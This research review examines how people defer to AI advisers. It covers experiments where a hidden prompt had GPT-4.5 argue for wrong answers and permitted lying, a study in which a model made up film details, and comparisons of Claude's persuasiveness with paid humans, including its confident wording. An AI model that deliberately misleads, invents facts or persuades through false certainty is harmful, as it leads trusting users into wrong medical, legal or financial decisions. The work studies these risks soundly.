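Professional-sounding answers usually differ from amateur ones in several ways at once, including vocabulary, spelling, structure and how many reasons they give. The skin cancer experiment compared written reasons with no written reasons, so it can't show whether clinical language mattered. A plain explanation such as "it looks lopsided" might have misled just as many people. In Bangalore, the chatbots had the same manner and differed only in the treatment. On HealthTap, doctors' answers got lower ratings than GPT-3's high-accuracy answers, perhaps because the doctors wrote less clearly.

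To isolate the effect of expert style, a study would need pairs of answers with the same claims, reasons, length and hedges. One version could read "concurrent use of ibuprofen and warfarin is well tolerated", and the other "it's fine to take ibuprofen while you're on warfarin". Both are wrong, so the study would also need correct answers in both styles. If the clinical style made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, they would be deferring to style. Including pharmacists, who could recognize the error in either version, would show whether knowledge removes the effect.

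Expert style could make advice less persuasive. The detailed expert roles that Xiao and colleagues tested made answers less clear, at least according to a model judge, and the HealthTap ratings suggest that readers value clarity. But a long drug name made Max more credible to at least one person in Bangalore. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether readers want to understand the advice or be told what to do.

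## Following an assistant that is often or always wrong

People who never learn whether an assistant's answers were right can follow one that is always wrong as readily as one that is always right. The best evidence comes from four experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people answered questions, discussed them with an assistant, and then answered again. Two other research groups tested how people answer quiz questions when they can consult or argue with an unreliable AI. None of these experiments gave a model an expert persona, so they measure how far people defer to an ordinary chatbot. A persona could raise or lower that level.

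### Assistants with good and bad records

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool (it falls). Participants got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

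Participants then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with "an advisor" that they knew might not always be correct. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. A hidden prompt told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one was right half the time. Every assistant agreed with the participant's first answer on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two, so participants couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them.

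On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Least sure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Least sure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Right and most sure about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
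| 3, conversation | Right and most sure about | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, hint only | Right and most sure about | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, hint only | Right and most sure about | No | 19% | – | 16% |

When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant's record made a large difference. Without this feedback, its record made no significant difference. The unhelpful assistant did slightly better than the helpful one in the third experiment (48% vs. 38%), but that gap could easily be due to chance. The first two experiments had 123 and 128 students and took place at different times, so their participants might have differed. The third randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, and the pattern was the same.

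Some people would have switched without any persuasion. Someone who is only 20% confident is close to guessing and might well pick the other option the second time. Jones and colleagues estimated the share who would switch by chance as

chance of switching = (1 − initial confidence) / 2

This averaged about 40% for the fifth question in the first experiment, so the unhelpful assistant's 61% there is less dramatic than it looks. In the third experiment, people had been 95% sure on average, and chance would account for only about 3%. Nearly all of the 48% who followed the unhelpful assistant without feedback had therefore given up a right answer.

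Every assistant was wrong on the fifth question of the third experiment, including the "helpful" one, which had been right on the first four. The 67% figure is the share of people who then gave up a right answer because the helpful assistant argued against it. Without feedback, the same assistant misled only 38%. The paper doesn't report a test of this difference, but with about 50 people in each group it is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback protected people from an assistant that was usually wrong, but it probably made them easier to mislead when a good assistant made a rare mistake. Similarly, the confidence scores that Behzad and colleagues tested were useful overall but made some errors more convincing.

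Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these assistants and lose it rather than gain it. In the second experiment, people followed the assistant about as often at the end as at the beginning, whatever its record. But the jump from 38% to 67% suggests that confirmed successes can also increase trust, at least when people firmly believe something different from what the assistant tells them.

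People's opinions of an assistant were sometimes sounder than their decisions about whether to follow its advice. In the first experiment, participants rated their willingness to follow the unhelpful assistant's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed it. They also couldn't tell why it had been wrong, and rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the model had been following an instruction to mislead them.

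### Hints, arguments and the truth

In the hint groups, people saw a single message stating which answer was correct, with no reasons and no chance to reply. Across all groups in the third experiment, 17% switched after a hint and 42% after a conversation. On the main measure, a good record increased the influence of hints about as much as that of conversations. People may therefore have treated the assistant's answers like any other signal that had proved reliable, without forming a special bond with the assistant through conversation.

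If false arguments were noticeably weaker than true ones, people could protect themselves without feedback. To test whether they are, Jones and colleagues pooled the first and fifth questions from their experiments, leaving out cases where the assistant's record could have distorted the comparison. Assistants changed people's answers 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% of the time when arguing for a wrong one.

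The truth's estimated advantage grew with people's initial confidence, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%, mainly because people who were both right and confident were harder to mislead. This larger advantage doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot because they don't know the answer. Even when people in this study were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong.

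True answers were more persuasive than false ones only when participants could discuss them with the assistant. On the first four questions of the third experiment, among people without feedback, assistants that disagreed with the participant persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 48% when arguing for a false one. When the assistant gave only a hint, without a conversation, the figures were 25% and 32%. Discussion may expose contradictions that a bare answer would hide. For example, one question describes a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and asks when it was half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and models that had to argue for day 5 admitted the error in 54% of conversations.

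Such admissions were rare, but they explain part of the advantage. Without them, the pooled difference between true and false arguments narrowly missed statistical significance. A model that gives a wrong answer by mistake might be less likely to retract it than one instructed to argue against the correct answer it would otherwise give.

Oddly, people who resisted false arguments didn't become warier of the assistant. When they received no feedback, they rejected many of the unhelpful assistant's claims on the first four questions, but on the fifth they followed it as often as others followed the helpful assistant. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

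### GPT-5 and human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online and had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Everyone seeking advice received feedback, and each adviser had either a helpful or a mixed record.

Over all five questions, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures don't measure how often people changed their minds, because they include questions on which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. They also don't measure how often people followed wrong advice, because the advisers were right about 70% of the time by design. But the model also had an advantage on first questions where the adviser disagreed with the participant, before either kind of adviser had a record (83% vs. 50%).

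On the fifth question, 90% of people switched to the model's answer when it had a helpful record, compared with 55% when its record was mixed. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference wasn't significant.

One reason may be that the human advisers often gave bad explanations for right answers. When they argued for the right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5% of GPT-5's. One adviser wrote that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". Participants learned from the feedback that such an adviser had been right, but the explanation gave them little reason to expect the adviser to be right again. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers'.

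Participants' beliefs about who was advising them seem to have mattered less than what the adviser wrote. The researchers didn't reveal whether the adviser was a person or a model. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI, but people who talked to a human were split about evenly on whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Those who took their human adviser for an AI followed the advice about as often as those who didn't (51% and 47%, though the paper doesn't specify which figure belongs to which group). This fits earlier experiments, in which labels only weakly affected decisions.

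The human advisers were also a weak comparison. They argued about physics puzzles they often couldn't solve, and on about half of the questions they had to argue against their own first answer, so the result doesn't suggest that patients would follow a chatbot over their doctor.

### Six questions about films

The participants in these experiments had to pick an answer, but a person who asks a chatbot for advice can also decide they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people that option in five experiments. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would tend to make them up.

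Some participants could get help from StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, presented as an unnamed AI. In the first experiment (1a), they asked it live. In the others, they saw one of three answers the model had given to each question in 1a. Participants chose whether to ask for the AI's answer, except in experiment 4, where it appeared automatically. The table covers the groups with no money at stake.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
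|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

The most widely quoted figures come from different experiments. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports side by side that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The drop in "I don't know" answers is from experiment 1b, where it was largest. The accuracy figures are averages over experiments 2, 3 and 4. The confidence figures are from experiment 2 alone, where "I don't know" answers fell only from 17% to 1%.

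Confidence in experiment 2 rose to about two and a half times its original level. The paper's abstract describes it as nearly doubling, which is true only of participants playing for money (38 to 74 out of 100). People also rated their confidence after declining to answer, which presumably lowered the average without AI, but this can't explain much of the gap. Even if every "I don't know" came with a rating of zero, the remaining answers would average only about 36.

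Accuracy here is the share of all six questions that a person got right, so "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer. Separating the two makes the harm clearer. In experiment 3, people without AI were right on 28% of questions, answered "I don't know" on 32% and were wrong on about 40%. With AI, they were wrong on about 88%. Using the AI led people to give wrong answers to many questions they would otherwise have declined, and to some they would otherwise have got right.

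Most people seem to have copied the AI. The paper describes the recorded answers as incorrect, but two of the 18 included details the researchers accepted as correct (a green turtle and a white uniform), so someone who copied the AI every time would get up to 11% right on average. The groups with AI got between 7% and 11%.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that, and the procedure gave them no feedback that would have revealed the errors. People who have found chatbots good at trivia may reasonably expect them to give the right color for a uniform, and newer models such as GPT-5.5 did answer most of these questions correctly. So the experiments show how badly a reasonable habit can fail when people can't tell that a question is beyond an AI's knowledge. They don't show that the habit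 is irrational, or that an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much.

The researchers also counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know", so some of the drop could come from people who hadn't wanted to make an effort and now had something to copy. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because, in experiments 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. When a reminder of these rules appeared with every question in experiment 3, people with access to the AI asked for its advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3), got 16% right instead of 11%, and declined 8% of questions instead of 2%.

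At those rates, the average participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it. Small payments made people somewhat more careful, but not nearly careful enough. The researchers didn't record whether people looked for answers elsewhere, so the experiments can't show how those who ignored the AI found better ones.

This much deference seems to conflict with the usual finding that people give advice too little weight. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milan-Bicocca, describes a study in which people consistently overrated their own judgment compared with an adviser's. They seemed to accept that an expert adviser knew more on average, but too often decided that the particular case was an exception. The results may differ because people in a typical judge-advisor experiment commit to an answer before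 they see the advice, and may then defend it. The film participants could see the AI's answer first, and most had no memory of the detail, so they may have adopted the AI's answer because they had no opinion of their own.

### Paid persuaders and confident wording

The human advisers in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues may not have tried very hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* gave human persuaders a reason to try by paying them when a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers earned money for right answers. In the first study, 888 people answered ten questions each, alone or while chatting with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

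| Persuader | Accuracy when persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude helped participants more than human persuaders did when it argued for the correct answer, and did about twice as much harm when it argued for a wrong one. Overall, participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. This 7.6-point gap is smaller than the 18-point gap between GPT-5 and human advisers paid a flat fee, though the models, questions and participants all differed.

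A second study used DeepSeek v3. The study had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared the model with those from the first study. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

The researchers suggest that models may persuade by sounding more certain. Human persuaders used hedges about 40% more often than the models did, while the models used more maximizers, such as "completely". To test whether this wording explained Claude's advantage, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which multiplies two estimates:

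advantage through wording = difference in wording between Claude and people × change in compliance that goes with that wording

Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than people did. Each extra maximizer per 100 words was associated with about 10.4 points more compliance, so this difference corresponds to roughly 1.5 points. In an analysis that also included length, hedges, boosters and emotional tone, the estimate was 1.4 points, less than a fifth of Claude's total advantage of 7.9 points.

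Claude hedged less than people did, but this study gives no evidence that the 40% difference explains the models' advantage in persuasion. Persuaders who hedged less weren't significantly more successful, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

The result for maximizers is weak evidence too. The researchers randomly assigned people to Claude or a human, but they didn't assign the wording. Claude averaged 70 words of argument per question, compared with 14 for people. Claude also used longer sentences and harder vocabulary. Maximizers might only be a sign of a style that persuades for other reasons, such as giving more facts. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

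The word lists also miss a lot. The paper's discussion gives "definitely" as an example of a maximizer, but the list used for the count doesn't include it. In one of the printed conversations, Claude insists that a painting is "definitely The Scream", and the count would have ignored the word "definitely". "Largely" appears on both the list of hedges and the list of boosters. The experiments that changed the wording of a fixed answer are much better evidence that confident wording affects trust.

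### Feedback from one's own knowledge

In the paid quiz, compliance with Claude's arguments for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while compliance with its arguments for correct answers didn't fall significantly. The same pattern appeared with DeepSeek but not with human persuaders. This seems to contradict Jones and colleagues' finding that, without feedback, people followed a bad assistant as readily as a good one.

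The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference. People got 70% of the quiz right on their own, and some questions were very easy, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Someone who knows the answer can tell that an adviser is wrong without being told. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Generally stubborn people would also produce some of this gap, but there was no such gap for human persuaders.

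Jones and colleagues removed this source of feedback by choosing the first four questions so that each person was confidently right about two and confidently wrong about two. When the assistant contradicted something the person felt sure of, it was therefore as likely to be correcting an error as making one. This arrangement is artificial, but it may resemble asking about an unfamiliar subject, where people can't use their own certainty to check the advice.

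Chatbot users could deliberately test an assistant by asking it things they already know, but the film questions show the limits of this approach. A model can be reliable on famous facts and invent obscure ones, so users who see it pass an easy test might also trust its answers about obscure facts.

### Missing feedback in medicine, law and finance

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in real life is often late, hard to interpret or missing altogether. In medicine, the outcome can even seem to confirm a wrong answer. Someone who takes ibuprofen with warfarin on a chatbot's advice will often notice nothing the first time, and may conclude the advice was sound. Someone who takes a useless remedy for a cold will recover anyway, and may credit the remedy.

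In law, following wrong advice can prevent a person from ever finding out that it was wrong. A tenant who gives up a deposit because a chatbot said the claim was hopeless won't learn that a court would have ordered the landlord to repay it. In finance, the person sees the result, but a single result barely distinguishes a good adviser from a bad one, because a reckless investment can make money in a good year and a sensible one can lose it.

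These are also fields where developers are likely to use expert personas. It isn't clear how much a persona would add to the deference that people already show. When people were unsure and had no feedback, around 89% switched to the assistant's answer regardless of its record, which leaves little room for an increase. A persona could have a larger effect when the assistant contradicts something people firmly believe, since only 38% to 48% switched in that case.

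The conversations contain one hint that claiming authority may not help. Jones and colleagues used a model to classify the arguments in each conversation, and found that appeals to authority were associated with about 0.56 times the odds of success, and flattery with about 1.5 times. But appeals to authority were rare, and their association with success was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for other features of the conversations. Assistants might also have appealed to authority mainly when people were already resisting. To measure the effect of a persona, researchers would have to assign it at random, with right and wrong answers and with and without feedback.
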